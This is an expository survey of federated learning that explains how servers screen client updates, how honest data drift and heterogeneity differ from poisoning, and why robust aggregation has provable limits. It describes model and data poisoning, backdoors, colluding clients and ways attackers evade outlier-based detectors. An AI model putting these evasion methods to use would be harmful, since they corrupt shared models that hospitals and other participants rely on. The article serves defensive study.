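# Telling data drift from malicious manipulation in federated learning without excluding honest participants

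## Federated learning and the screening of client updates

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stay in many separate places. Each client, such as a phone, hospital or bank, trains a copy of the model on its own records and sends a central server only the resulting change in the model's parameters. The server merges these changes to improve the shared model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues named the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). They had phones in mind, because what people type and photograph is good training material but much of it is too private to copy to a data centre.

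In this arrangement, the server cannot check the clients' work because it receives only a long list of numbers from each client, not the examples used to produce it. An odd-looking list may come from an attacker, a fault, or an honest client with unusual or changing data. Screening is an attempt to tell these cases apart, or at least to limit the damage when that isn't possible.

### One round of training

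Training proceeds in rounds. In federated averaging (FedAvg), the algorithm that McMahan and colleagues introduced, a round goes as follows.

1. The server picks a random fraction of the clients and sends each of them the current parameters $w_t$.
2. Each chosen client $k$ makes one or more passes over its own $n_k$ examples in small batches. After each batch it shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that reduces the model's error on that batch (stochastic gradient descent).
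3. The client sends back its new parameters $w_{t+1}^k$. The difference from where it started, $\Delta_k = w_{t+1}^k - w_t$, is its update.
4. The server averages what it has received, giving each client weight in proportion to its number of examples.

With $S_t$ for the clients taking part and $n$ for the total number of examples they hold, the last step is

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k \in S_t} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^k = w_t + \sum_{k \in S_t} \frac{n_k}{n}\, \Delta_k .$$

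Suppose a model has a single parameter, currently 0.50, and three clients hold 100, 300 and 600 examples. Their updates are +0.10, −0.10 and +0.05. The average, weighted by number of examples, is 0.1 × 0.10 − 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.01, so the parameter moves to 0.51.

Suppose the smallest client wants the parameter to be 2.00. The other two contributions happen to cancel, so it can send an update of +15, which contributes +1.5 after weighting by one tenth. More generally, Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) prove in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* that if the server combines updates by any fixed weighted sum in which every client has nonzero weight, one client that knows the others' updates can make the result equal any vector it likes. The server could cancel the effect by setting that client's weight to zero, but they point out that it would first have to identify that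 client.

FedAvg has no step for screening client updates. McMahan and colleagues note that a deployed system would have to cope with client datasets that change and with clients that send corrupted updates, but they leave both outside their study. They also note that the server can average updates without knowing who sent them, so clients could submit them anonymously, and that the server has no reason to keep an update after applying it. Any screening that tracks a client from round to round has to give up some of that privacy.

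### Heterogeneity

Honest clients' updates also differ, because their data differ. One person's typing does not represent everyone's, and some people type far more than others. Such data are called non-IID, meaning that the clients' examples are not independent draws from the same distribution. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues, 2025) sorts differences in clients' data by whether they concern labels (hospitals that specialise in different diseases), inputs (street photographs from cities and from the countryside) or the amount of data.

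Experimenters commonly simulate heterogeneous clients by dividing a public dataset unevenly among them. They usually draw each client's class proportions from a Dirichlet distribution, which generates random proportions that add up to one. A client that draws 70% cats, 25% trucks and 5% frogs, for example, is given images in those proportions. A parameter α controls how uneven the division is. In *Measuring the Effects of Non-Identical Data Distribution for Federated Visual Classification*, Hsu, Qi and Brown (2019) explain that all clients have the same mix as α approaches infinity, while each client holds a single class as α approaches zero.

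Hsu and colleagues split the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, small photographs in ten classes, among 100 clients with 500 images each. In the most skewed settings, FedAvg reached only 30.1% accuracy even though no client was malicious, against 86.0% for ordinary training on the pooled data. Accuracy rose to 76.9% when the server added momentum, a running accumulation of past updates that damps the swings from round to round. The clients with one or two classes had therefore been sending updates that were both unusual and useful, which suggests that any rule that treats unusual updates as malicious risks rejecting useful ones.

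Values of α from different papers are not always comparable. Hsu and colleagues multiply α by the overall class proportions, so with ten equally common classes each class gets a Dirichlet parameter of α/10. *Rethinking LoRA for Data Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2026) gives each class the full α, so its "severe" setting of 0.5 corresponds to α = 5 in the earlier paper. Under the newer convention, with ten classes, the chance that two random examples from one client share a label is (1 + α)/(1 + 10α) on average. This is 25% at α = 0.5 and 55% at α = 0.1, compared with 10% for a client with equal shares of all ten classes.

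The method varies how many cats each client has, but all the cats come from the same pool and the division normally stays fixed throughout training, so it reproduces only differences between clients at one time. Simulating data drift, where a client's data change over time without anyone intending harm, requires a different set-up.

### Poisoning

Poisoning is deliberate corruption of the shared model. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), provides the vocabulary that most of the field uses. NIST (2026) released a draft successor on 9 November, focused on attacks on agentic systems, with comments open until 18 December.

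One difference is in what the attacker corrupts. In data poisoning, the attacker tampers with the training examples, for instance by relabelling stop signs as speed limits. The client then trains normally and sends the server an update computed from false data. In model poisoning, the attacker falsifies the update directly. A crude version computes the honest update, reverses its sign and enlarges it. The +15 in the example above was also model poisoning.

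Attacks also differ in their aim. An availability attack makes the model worse on everything. According to Vassilev and colleagues, such attacks on federated learning usually require control of a large share of the clients, and the poisoning tends to show up in ordinary accuracy figures because the damage is so broad. A backdoor leaves the model working normally except on inputs the attacker has chosen, such as images with a small patch in one corner, so accuracy on ordinary test data may hardly change. It can also take very few participants. Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues recount an experiment on handwritten digits in which two fake clients caused the final model to read 96.2% of ones as sevens. Most backdoors fade, however, if the compromised clients stop taking part regularly.

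Much of the theory sets motive aside and models Byzantine clients, which may send any update, whether through malice or malfunction. The worst-case assumption is that these clients cooperate and know everything, including the other clients' updates and the server's defence. This approach produces strong theorems, but it blurs the distinction between malicious clients and honest ones with unusual data, which screening is meant to make. Blanchard and colleagues list biases in how data samples are distributed among the machines as one practical cause of Byzantine failure. On that reading, an honest client with skewed data counts as a fault to be tolerated.

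### Combining updates without trusting them

Robust aggregation replaces the weighted average with a rule whose result a minority of bad updates cannot shift arbitrarily far. Three such rules are common in the literature. As an example for comparing them, suppose five clients with equal amounts of data send one-number updates of −0.10, 0.04, 0.05, 0.07 and 15, where the last is an attack. The plain average is about 3.01.

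*Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) analyses two rules that treat each parameter separately. The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value for each parameter, which is 0.05 in this example. The trimmed mean removes a fixed fraction of the largest values and the same fraction of the smallest, then averages the rest. Removing one value from each end leaves 0.04, 0.05 and 0.07, which have a mean of about 0.053.

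Krum, the rule that Blanchard and colleagues propose, looks at whole updates instead. With $n$ clients of which up to $f$ are Byzantine, the server takes each update in turn, finds the $n - f - 2$ others closest to it, and adds up the squared distances:

$$s(i) = \sum_{j \,\in\, \text{nearest } n-f-2} \lVert \Delta_i - \Delta_j \rVert^2 .$$

It then applies the update with the lowest score and discards the others. In the example, each score uses two neighbours. The update 0.05 has the lowest score, at 0.0005, while −0.10 scores 0.042 and the attack scores about 446.

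Krum counts only near neighbours to guard against collusion. If the score included every distance, some attackers could send enormous updates to pull the centre of the whole group away, and an accomplice's update placed at the displaced centre would be selected. Krum also requires $n \geq 2f + 3$ clients. At most $f$ of the $n - f - 2$ neighbours can be Byzantine, so this condition guarantees that every score includes the distance to at least one honest update. Krum therefore needs at least five clients to tolerate one Byzantine client, and at least 23 to tolerate ten.

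Using only one update wastes much of the honest clients' work, so practitioners tend to prefer MultiKrum, which averages the $m$ updates with the best scores. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, gave the first proof that MultiKrum is robust, nine years after the original paper proposed the method.

All three rules stopped the attack in the example, but they also gave the unusual honest client, which sent −0.10, almost no influence on the result. They therefore returned values near 0.05, while the average of the four honest updates is 0.015. If that client had sent −10 instead, none of the three results would have changed.

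Bareilles and colleagues give a measure that shows this is no accident of the numbers. Their robustness coefficient $\kappa^*$ is the largest possible value, over all sets of updates and all choices of which $n - f$ clients are honest, of

$$\frac{\lVert \text{output of the rule} - \text{average of the honest updates} \rVert^2}{\text{variance of the honest updates}} .$$

No rule can bring this ratio below $f/(n - 2f)$, since the server receives the same updates whichever clients are honest. With five clients, one of them an attacker, the minimum is one third. Because the denominator is the spread among the honest clients, the guarantee permits larger errors the more those clients differ.

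The original proofs exclude this problem by assumption. Blanchard and colleagues assume that honest updates are independent draws from one distribution, and Yin and colleagues assume the same of the data. In *SpectralKrum*, Tripathi, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested the case where clients' data follow different distributions, using CIFAR-10 with a Dirichlet split at α = 0.1. Krum averaged only 26–28% accuracy across their attacks, worse than the simple median. They attribute this to honest updates forming several groups, so that Krum may jump between groups or select an attacker's update placed in the middle.

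### Detection and its errors

Detection differs from robust aggregation. A detector labels a client or an update as honest or malicious, and the server acts on the label. It may leave out the update or bar the client. A robust aggregation rule produces only a combined update. With the median, for example, a client whose value was ignored in one round is treated like any other client in the next. In practice the two overlap, and Vassilev and colleagues observe that most of the robust rules proposed for federated learning do try to identify and exclude malicious updates. A poor aggregation rule makes the shared model less accurate, even when there is no attacker, but a poor detector can also lead to a particular hospital being excluded from the project.

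Two rates describe a detector's performance:

$$\text{true-positive rate} = \frac{\text{malicious clients flagged}}{\text{all malicious clients}}, \qquad \text{false-positive rate} = \frac{\text{honest clients flagged}}{\text{all honest clients}} .$$

A stricter detector generally raises both the true-positive rate and the false-positive rate. The chance that a flagged client is malicious also depends on how common attackers are. Suppose 20 of 1,000 clients are malicious and a detector has a true-positive rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5%. It flags 18 attackers and 49 honest clients, so nearly three quarters of the flagged clients are honest.

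Repeated screening raises an honest client's risk of being falsely accused. At a false-positive rate of 1% per round, an honest client that takes part in 50 rounds has about a 39% chance of at least one false accusation, if the errors are independent. They probably aren't, because a client whose data are always unusual is likely to trip the same detector repeatedly, while typical clients never do. The average false-positive rate can therefore be low even when nearly all the errors fall on the same few participants, quite possibly the ones whose data the shared model most lacks. Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues warn generally that outlier-based detectors may struggle to separate natural variation from attack.

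Constant heterogeneity is easier to handle than a change, since a server can in principle learn that one clinic is always different. Suppose a hospital's updates have stayed close to the others' for forty rounds, but in round 41 its update points in a new direction. The hospital may have bought a new scanner or begun admitting a different group of patients, in which case the model needs this update, or someone may have taken over its machine. The server has to decide what to do before the next round begins, using the update itself, the other clients' updates, whatever it has kept from the previous forty rounds, and perhaps a small set of test examples.

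## What separates data drift from manipulation

A change in a client's data can be defined exactly in terms of probability, but deciding whether somebody made that change to do harm requires judging motive. The literature often conflates these two questions with each other and with a third, whether the change makes the model worse.

### What can change in a client's data

Let $x$ be an input, such as an X-ray image, and $y$ the right answer for it, such as "fracture". At time $t$, client $c$ draws its examples from a joint distribution $P_c^{(t)}(x,y)$, which gives the probability of each combination of input and answer. Jothimurugesan, Hsieh and colleagues (2023), in *Federated Learning under Distributed Concept Drift*, define drift at client $c$ as a change in this distribution from one time step to the next:

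$$P_c^{(t)}(x,y) \neq P_c^{(t-1)}(x,y).$$

A joint distribution factors in two ways,

$$P(x,y) = P(x)\,P(y \mid x) = P(y)\,P(x \mid y),$$

and the kinds of drift differ in which factor changes.

- Changed inputs (covariate shift): $P(x)$ changes while $P(y \mid x)$ stays the same. Forsman and Jakobson (2026), in *Detection and Adaptation of Staggered Concept Drift in Federated Online Learning*, give the example of a truck fleet that trains a model to predict energy use from readings such as speed, engine load and road gradient. If the trucks move to steeper routes, the model meets new inputs, but a given set of readings still implies the same energy use.
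- Changed label frequencies (label shift): $P(y)$ changes while $P(x \mid y)$ stays the same. Jothimurugesan and colleagues use satellite images taken over 16 years, in which African places of worship became rarer and single-unit houses more common. What changed was the mix of building types, while each type looked the same from above.
- Changed concept (concept drift): $P(y \mid x)$ changes. After an engine software update, a truck uses a different amount of energy at the same readings.

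Many authors, including Jothimurugesan and colleagues, call all of these concept drift. The narrower meaning is more useful for screening because it covers only changes that make new data contradict old data. One model can in principle make accurate predictions for both flat and steep routes, but if only half the trucks have the new software, no model given only these readings can be accurate for all of them.

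The categories overlap. Suppose a shadow appears on 80% of scans from patients with a disease and on 10% of scans from patients without it. If 10% of patients have the disease, the probability that a patient with a shadow has it is 0.08/(0.08 + 0.09), or 47%. If an outbreak raises the share of patients with the disease to 30%, that probability rises to 77%. The disease looks the same on scans, so this is label shift, but the best guess for a scan with a shadow has changed from healthy to ill. An honest hospital in an outbreak could therefore send an update that reverses the model's predictions on familiar images, which is also what an attacker who flips labels tries to achieve.

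### How drift arrives

Drift can be sudden, as when a sensor fails. In gradual drift, old and new data alternate for a while, with the new data taking a growing share. For example, a hospital that moves patients to a new scanner at a steady rate over ten weeks would produce about 30% of its images on the new machine after three weeks. Recurring drift brings back an earlier distribution, as with seasonal price patterns in electricity markets. Timing alone doesn't show that a participant is honest, since an attacker can also start abruptly, phase in the poisoning, or stop and start again.

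In federated learning, drift can also be staggered, meaning that it reaches clients at different times. Jothimurugesan and colleagues give the example of a next-word prediction app as "war" becomes the usual word after "Ukraine". People learn the news at different times, so at first only a small group of phones, those with the most current data, sends updates that favour the new word. These updates push the model in one unusual direction. Updates from colluding attackers who wanted the app to suggest an insult after a politician's name would look much the same, and robust aggregation rules such as the median or Krum would tend to suppress both.

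*Federated Learning Under Concept Drift* (Mahdi, Pardede and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes local drift, a change in one client's distribution, from global drift, a change in the average of all clients' distributions, weighted by how much data each client has. If a client has 1% of the data, even a complete change in its distribution moves the overall probability of any event by at most one percentage point. The paper concludes that local drift "can safely be ignored" if it leaves the overall pattern intact.

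The satellite images are a reason to doubt this. The mix of building types changed slowly worldwide but faster in Africa. After a major shift in 2014, a model trained on all regions reached only 48% accuracy on African images, against 66% on the rest of the world. Some of that gap may predate the shift, but a server tracking only the worldwide mix could easily have failed to detect the change in Africa.

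Averages can also hide drift because the clients' changes cancel out. Jagtani, Ropinski and Kasneci, in *Explainable Federated Learning*, simulated a drift after round 20 that made one input more important for some clients. The input's measured contribution to the model's performance rose at a client with changed data and fell at one with unchanged data, while the average stayed flat. A client's measurements can therefore change sharply even if its own data never do, because other clients' data have altered the shared model it evaluates.

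### Heterogeneity and "client drift"

In the same notation, heterogeneity is $P_i^{(t)} \neq P_j^{(t)}$, a difference between two clients, whereas drift is a change in one client over time. A server that has seen an unusual clinic only once cannot tell whether the clinic has changed or was always different.

"Client drift" usually refers to an effect of optimisation, in which local training pulls the clients' models apart even though their data don't change. Suppose a model has one parameter $w$, and two equally weighted clients have errors $\tfrac12 w^2$ and $\tfrac32 (w-4)^2$. Their total error is lowest at $w = 3$. If each client takes one small step per round, averaging leads the model to 3. If each trains until its own error is as low as possible, one sends back 0 and the other 4, so the average is 2 in every round. More local training can therefore make the clients' models diverge without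 any data drift or attack.

Sáinz-Pardo Díaz and López García (2026), in *Privacy Preserving Machine Learning Workflow*, use the same term for a client whose data distribution differs significantly from the pooled distribution of the others, which is closer to heterogeneity. They propose to detect it from the distance between two clients' trained parameters, relative to their average size:

$$d_{i,j} = \frac{\lVert w_i - w_j \rVert}{\tfrac12\left(\lVert w_i \rVert + \lVert w_j \rVert\right)} .$$

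For the two models in the example, 0 and 4, the measure equals 2, its highest possible value, although both clients are honest and neither has changed. Sáinz-Pardo Díaz and López García tested the measure on ten simulated clients with synthetic cancer records, one client per country. No client stood out, so the experiment does not show whether the measure can distinguish an attack from an honest difference.

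### Intent, truth and harm

Sáinz-Pardo Díaz and López García also count mismatched imaging equipment, worn equipment and labelling errors as unintentional poisoning, and they suggest removing such clients or grouping similar ones. In *ASMR*, Konstantin, Fuchs and Mukhopadhyay (2025) call any update that degrades the shared model "malfunctioning", whether the cause is a broken device, faulty image acquisition or an attack, and their method excludes all such updates. By contrast, in *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining*, Korycki and Krawczyk (2020) give a suddenly damaged sensor as an example of ordinary drift, to which the entire system has to adapt. Jothimurugesan and colleagues use "model poisoning" for the result of merging honest clients with conflicting concepts into one group.

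These authors use the words differently partly because they have different questions in mind:

- Intent: did somebody mean to harm the model?
- Truth: do the data describe the client's world accurately?
- Harm: does the update make the model worse?

In the threat model of *EnCAgg* (2026), malicious clients decide in each round whether to send a poisoned update or a genuine one that earns the server's trust. When such a client sends a genuine update, its intent is still hostile, but its data may be true and the update useful.

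Whether an update looks harmful depends on whose examples the server tests it on. After concept drift at one hospital, its update may improve predictions there and worsen them everywhere else. Jothimurugesan and colleagues train several models for different groups of clients because, they point out, earlier methods suppressed updates from drifting clients and so failed to learn the minority's concept.

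The experiments in *ASMR* avoid this difficulty. Konstantin and colleagues randomly divided 100,000 tissue images equally among ten clients. To simulate unreliable clients, they added flaws such as grease spots and blood cells covering the tissue, choosing flaws that had a large effect on the shared model's performance. No honest client had data that were both unusual and useful, so the results don't show how much excluding such a client would harm the shared model. Konstantin and colleagues name heterogeneous data as the next thing to test.

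### Five hard cases

| Case | Intent to harm? | True to the client's world? | Harm to the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital with a new scanner | No | Yes | Possibly at other hospitals, but leaving the update out harms this one |
| Broken sensor | No | True to what the sensor reports, false to what it should measure | Usually, unless the model has to keep working with that sensor |
| Honest client that mislabels | No | No | Depends on how many labels are wrong and whether the errors follow a pattern |
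| True but rare subgroup | No | Yes | Average accuracy may fall while the subgroup's accuracy rises |
| Attacker who submits real but selected data | Yes | Each record is true, but the collection misleads | Yes, if the selection works |

The broken sensor shows why the words can reasonably be used in different ways. Suppose a client's thermometer reads five degrees too high. If a model serves only this client and will keep receiving readings from that thermometer, learning the error improves its predictions. But the same update would make a model that serves the other clients learn a false relation between temperature and outcome, so it makes sense to exclude it there.

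Honest mislabelling can differ from manipulation only in intent. If a clinic's staff consistently confuse two types of pneumonia, the clinic will send exactly the same update as an attacker who swaps those two labels on the same images and trains in the same way. The clinic would presumably correct the mistake if someone pointed it out, but the update contains no evidence of that.

Overall accuracy can be a misleading measure of harm when an update affects a rare subgroup. Suppose the subgroup makes up 2% of the test examples, and an update raises accuracy on it from 50% to 80% but lowers accuracy on everyone else from 90% to 89%. Overall accuracy falls from 89.2% to 88.8%, so a server that checks only that figure would reject the update. Whether the subgroup's large gain is worth the majority's small loss depends on what the model is for, and labeling the client malicious doesn't answer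 that question.

An attacker can do damage without falsifying any records. Suppose a lender has made 100 loans in one district, of which 10 defaulted. It trains on all 10 defaults but only 10 of the 90 repaid loans. Every record would pass an audit, but together they misrepresent the district, showing a default rate of 50% instead of 10%. An honest lender with the same 20 records, from a district where half of borrowers do default, would compute an identical update, so no test on the update alone could tell the two lenders apart.

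### Adversarial concept drift

Korycki and Krawczyk study the difference between real and fake change in a single stream of labelled examples, not in federated learning. A drift detector monitors the stream and signals when a classifier should retrain on recent data. In adversarial concept drift, an attacker injects false data that imitate a change. Korycki and Krawczyk argue that existing detectors measure only how far new data differ from old, and so respond to a fake change as they would to a real one.

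Korycki and Krawczyk describe two forms of attack. In instance-based poisoning, the attacker injects individual corrupted examples, such as ones with flipped labels. They say these examples don't trigger a false alarm but can slow or exaggerate the response to a real drift. In concept-based poisoning, the injected examples form a coherent group, like data from a real population. Outlier filters miss these examples because they resemble one another, and the classifier can end up retraining on the attacker's data.

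An attacker can also inject poisoned examples during a real drift to contradict the change. Suppose card fraudsters switch from large payments to small ones. An attacker who keeps adding small fraudulent payments labelled as legitimate makes the old pattern appear to hold. The classifier then receives contradictory examples and adapts slowly or not at all. Because the poisoned examples match earlier data better than the genuine ones do, a detector that flags departures from earlier data would accept the poisoned examples and flag the genuine ones.

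Their own detector uses a restricted Boltzmann machine, a small neural network that learns to reproduce its inputs from a compressed representation.

1. The network takes a batch of 25 to 100 examples and reconstructs the features and label of each.
2. It computes each example's reconstruction error,
$$R = \sqrt{\sum_i (x_i - \tilde{x}_i)^2 + \sum_k (y_k - \tilde{y}_k)^2}\,,$$
where $\tilde{x}_i$ and $\tilde{y}_k$ are the reconstructed values and $y_k$ is 1 for the example's class and 0 for every other class. It then averages the errors over the batch.
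3. The detector fits a trend line to recent averages and tests whether the trend for one batch helps to forecast the trend for the next. If it doesn't, the detector signals drift.

Two additions protect the network from poisoned data. A robust training rule reduces the influence of examples with extreme errors. A modified energy function, the formula that determines which patterns the network treats as probable, includes a model of noise and a switch for each input feature, so the network can ignore values that look corrupted. The detector is designed to keep suspicious data from distorting its record of what is normal and to signal any change that remains, but it never labels a drift as malicious.

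Korycki and Krawczyk base this approach on the expectation that real drift becomes increasingly present as the stream continues, while attacks may be periodic and usually make up a small part of the data. Neither expectation is reliable in federated learning, because seasonal drift is also periodic and an attacker who controls a client can poison all of that client's data.

The experiments tested the detector on 12 streams, six artificial and six real, each with 1 million to 9.6 million examples. Instance-based poisoning gave 5% to 25% of the examples a randomly chosen wrong label. Concept-based poisoning inserted 10 to 100 artificial concepts of 250 examples each, which is at most 25,000 examples, or 2.5% of the shortest streams. The experiments compared the detector with five established ones, each attached to the same type of classifier, by measuring how well the classifier performed.

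Their summary score at attack level $l$ is $(M_0 - M_l)/M_0$, where $M_0$ is performance on the clean stream and $M_l$ is performance at that level. This formula measures a loss, so lower scores should be better, yet their tables rank higher scores as better. The scores can therefore be used to rank detectors, but not to say what percentage of accuracy a detector preserved.

On that ranking, the new detector came first on all 12 streams under both kinds of attack. Its scores average 0.82 for instance-based and 0.75 for concept-based poisoning, while the best-ranked competitor averages 0.66 and 0.46. In a separate comparison that included streams with few labels, each protection helped most against a different attack:

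| Version of the detector | Instance-based | Concept-based |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 0.58 | 0.35 |
| Robust training rule only | 0.71 | 0.48 |
| Modified energy function only | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Both | 0.76 | 0.70 |

These figures come from the 2020 preprint, and Korycki and Krawczyk (2024) have since published a two-page *Correction* to the journal article.

Korycki and Krawczyk's results are decent evidence that filtering helps a classifier withstand crude poisoning. They are much weaker evidence that the detector can tell real drift from fake, because the study measured the classifier's performance and did not count how many real drifts the detector caught or how many fake ones it ignored. The simulated attacks also don't fit the paper's own distinction between adversarial drift and ordinary noise, which rests on the attacker's malicious intent and careful design. The instance-based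 attacks flip labels at random, as a careless annotator might. A detector that resists these flips would also resist data from an honest client with random labelling errors.

The method also needs the labelled examples, which a federated server never receives. An honest client could run it locally to guard against false data from, say, a hacked sensor, but a malicious client could skip it or lie about the result.

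### What a server can find out

Of the three questions, a server has the best chance of answering whether an update is harmful. If it has suitable test examples, it can apply the update to a copy of the model and measure the change in accuracy. The result holds only for the people and situations those examples represent, so the test can miss a backdoor.

Only indirect evidence is available for telling drift from manipulation. If several hospitals in a region report the same change in the same month, an outbreak becomes more plausible. A purchase record for a new scanner makes it more likely that a sudden change in one hospital's updates is honest. But such evidence may not rule out an attack, since an attacker could wait to start until the new scanner arrives.

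Intent doesn't appear in an update. A server may infer it from behaviour that honest training would rarely produce, such as a dozen clients sending nearly identical, enormous updates, though a faulty software release could cause the same thing. A server can often decide how much weight to give an update without knowing the intent behind it. Intent matters more when the server decides what to do about the client, because an attacker, unlike a broken sensor, will adapt to the server's defences.

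## Why client updates alone may not settle the question

The server may be unable to determine the average of the honest clients' updates, even if it doesn't try to judge intent. The same set of updates can fit two different groups of honest clients with different averages.

### One set of updates, two honest groups

The argument has three premises:

- The server sees only the clients' updates.
- The server doesn't know which clients are honest, though it may know the maximum number that are not.
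- Honest clients may send different updates, because their data differ.

It also relies on a Byzantine client being able to send exactly what an honest client with unusual data would send.

In a simple example, a model has one parameter and ten clients, at most two of them malicious. Two clients report 10, six report 5 and two report 0. If the clients reporting 0 are malicious, the honest average is (2 × 10 + 6 × 5)/8 = 6.25. If the clients reporting 10 are malicious, it is (6 × 5 + 2 × 0)/8 = 3.75. The server receives the same ten numbers in both cases, so it has no basis for producing different estimates. Since the two averages are 2.5 apart, any estimate is off by at least 1.25 in one of the cases.

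The best answer is 5, which is both the median and the midpoint between them. Choosing at random doesn't help, because the expected errors in the two cases still add up to at least 2.5. More rounds don't help either if the clients keep reporting the same values.

Now suppose the clients reporting 10 are two honest hospitals whose data drift until they report 15, and the attackers respond by moving from 0 to −5. The honest average is 7.5 if the low pair is lying and 2.5 if the high pair is, so the unavoidable error doubles to 2.5. The hospitals' drift lets the attackers cause a larger error, provided the server has no reason to rule out −5 as drift.

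The problem also arises when only one group stands out. Suppose two clients report 10 and eight report 5. The two outliers may be attackers, in which case the honest average is 5. But the attackers could also be two of the eight, sending 5 to make two honest clients with drifting data look isolated. The honest average is then 6.25. Since the server can't tell these cases apart from the updates alone, it can't guarantee an error below 0.625, half the gap between the two averages.

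Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, make the same argument about a single strange update, which may be an attack or a valuable sample of rare data. They derive from this ambiguity a lower bound on error that holds no matter how long training runs or how many gradients the server collects. Asking clients for more detail wouldn't remove the ambiguity, since attackers can invent details that make their updates look honest.

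### How heterogeneity limits robustness

Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, calculate how the unavoidable error depends on the differences between honest clients. Let $\mathcal{L}_i(\theta)$ be client $i$'s loss, its average error when the model has parameters $\theta$. The gradient $\nabla \mathcal{L}_i(\theta)$ lists the slopes of that loss, and a client that takes one small training step sends an update proportional to the negative gradient. Let $H$ be the set of honest clients and $\mathcal{L}_H$ their average loss. The clients satisfy $(G,B)$-gradient dissimilarity if, for every $\theta$,

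$$\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{i \in H} \lVert \nabla \mathcal{L}_i(\theta) - \nabla \mathcal{L}_H(\theta) \rVert^2 \;\leq\; G^2 + B^2 \lVert \nabla \mathcal{L}_H(\theta) \rVert^2 .$$

The left side is the variance of the honest gradients. In *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD*, Ruan, Wang and Liu (2026) explain that $G$ reflects the gap between the models that suit individual clients and the model that suits them all on average, and $B$ reflects differences in the scale of the clients' gradients.

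Earlier theory mostly used $G$ alone, which fails even for simple regression. Allouah and colleagues give an example with two clients whose gradients are $\theta$ and 0. Their variance, $\theta^2/4$, grows without limit, so no fixed $G$ can bound it. But the average gradient is $\theta/2$, so the inequality holds with $G = 0$ and $B^2 = 1$.

Their theorem covers any distributed algorithm facing $f$ Byzantine clients out of $n$, with $G > 0$. Write $\beta = f/n$ for the Byzantine share. To guarantee a loss within some finite $\varepsilon$ of the honest clients' minimum, the algorithm needs $\beta$ to be below $1/(2+B^2)$. Even then, the guarantee can be no better than

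$$\varepsilon_{\min} = \frac{G^2}{8\mu}\cdot\frac{\beta}{1-(2+B^2)\beta}\,,$$

where $\mu$ is a lower limit on the curvature of the honest clients' average loss. The fraction $1/(2+B^2)$ is the breakdown point. Once the Byzantine share reaches it, no algorithm can guarantee any limit on the error for all problems with that $G$ and $B$.

| $B^2$ | Breakdown point | Most attackers tolerable among 100 clients | Minimum $\varepsilon$ with 5 attackers among 100, in units of $G^2/8\mu$ |
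|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 (50%) | 49 | 0.056 |
| 1 | 1/3 (33%) | 33 | 0.059 |
| 2 | 1/4 (25%) | 24 | 0.063 |
| 8 | 1/10 (10%) | 9 | 0.100 |

The proof constructs two scenarios like those of the ten clients, but also varies how strongly each client's loss depends on the parameters. It uses three groups:

- $f$ clients have loss $\frac{\alpha}{2}\lVert\theta - z\rVert^2$, which is lowest at $z$.
- $n - 2f$ clients have loss $\frac{1}{2K}\lVert\theta\rVert^2$, which is lowest at 0 but nearly flat when $K$ is large.
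- $f$ clients have loss $\frac{\alpha}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2$, which is also lowest at 0 but rises more steeply.

In one scenario the Byzantine clients are the $f$ whose stated loss is steep around 0, so the best honest model lies between 0 and $z$. In the other they are the $f$ favouring $z$, so the best honest model is 0. The server sees the same thing in both, and Allouah and colleagues show that every possible $\theta$ has an excess loss of at least

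$$\frac{f^2\alpha^2\,\lVert z\rVert^2}{8\,(n-f)\,\bigl(f\alpha + (n-2f)/K\bigr)}$$

in one of them.

Suppose $n = 10$, $f = 2$, $\alpha = 1$ and the pair favouring $z$ is honest. If $K = 1$, all the losses are equally steep and the best model is $0.25z$. If $K = 30$, the majority's losses are so flat that the best model moves to $0.91z$. Two clients can thus largely determine the best model for all eight honest ones, and the server can't tell whether those two are honest.

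Allouah and colleagues finish the proof by making $K$ and the distance to $z$ as large as the dissimilarity condition allows. At or above the breakdown point, $K$ has no upper limit, so the error is also unbounded. Below the breakdown point, the largest allowed $K$ gives the bound on $\varepsilon$.

If each client in the original ten-client example has the loss $\frac12(\theta - a_i)^2$, where $a_i$ is the number it reports, then $B = 0$, $\mu = 1$ and $G^2 = 4.69$, and the theorem gives a minimum excess loss of 0.20. The actual minimum is $\frac12 \times 1.25^2 = 0.78$. The theorem's figure is lower because its construction has an outlying group on only one side. A server can therefore face a larger unavoidable error than the formula gives.

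Allouah and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on handwritten digits, with ten honest clients that each held a single digit and one to nine attackers that reversed the sign of their gradients. All four robust aggregation rules failed once attackers exceeded a quarter of the clients, well below the half that earlier theory allowed. This fits the theorem, but it doesn't prove that a better rule would also fail.

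### How drift changes the limits

For convex losses, Allouah and colleagues show that the dissimilarity condition holds with

$$G^2 = \frac{2}{|H|}\sum_{i\in H}\lVert\nabla\mathcal{L}_i(\theta_*)\rVert^2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad B^2 = \frac{2L_{\max}}{\mu} - 1 ,$$

where $\theta_*$ is the best model for the honest clients together and $L_{\max}$ is the largest curvature of any honest client's loss. These values are sufficient, not necessarily the smallest possible, but they show how drift can matter.

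Drift raises $G$ when it makes the best shared model fit some clients less well. Suppose every client's loss has curvature 1, and staggered drift has so far shifted the best parameter by $d$ for a share $p$ of clients. The variance of gradients across all clients is then $p(1-p)d^2$. It is $0.09d^2$ when a tenth of the clients have changed, peaks at $0.25d^2$ when half have, and returns to zero once all have, so the server is most vulnerable partway through the change.

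The kind of drift matters too. A change in inputs alone, such as steeper truck routes, can leave $G$ at or near zero if the model is flexible enough. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that when $G$ is zero, training can reach the exact optimum despite attackers, if the attackers are few enough relative to $B^2$. Concept drift that affects only some clients rules this out, because their data then conflict with other clients' data and $G$ can't be zero.

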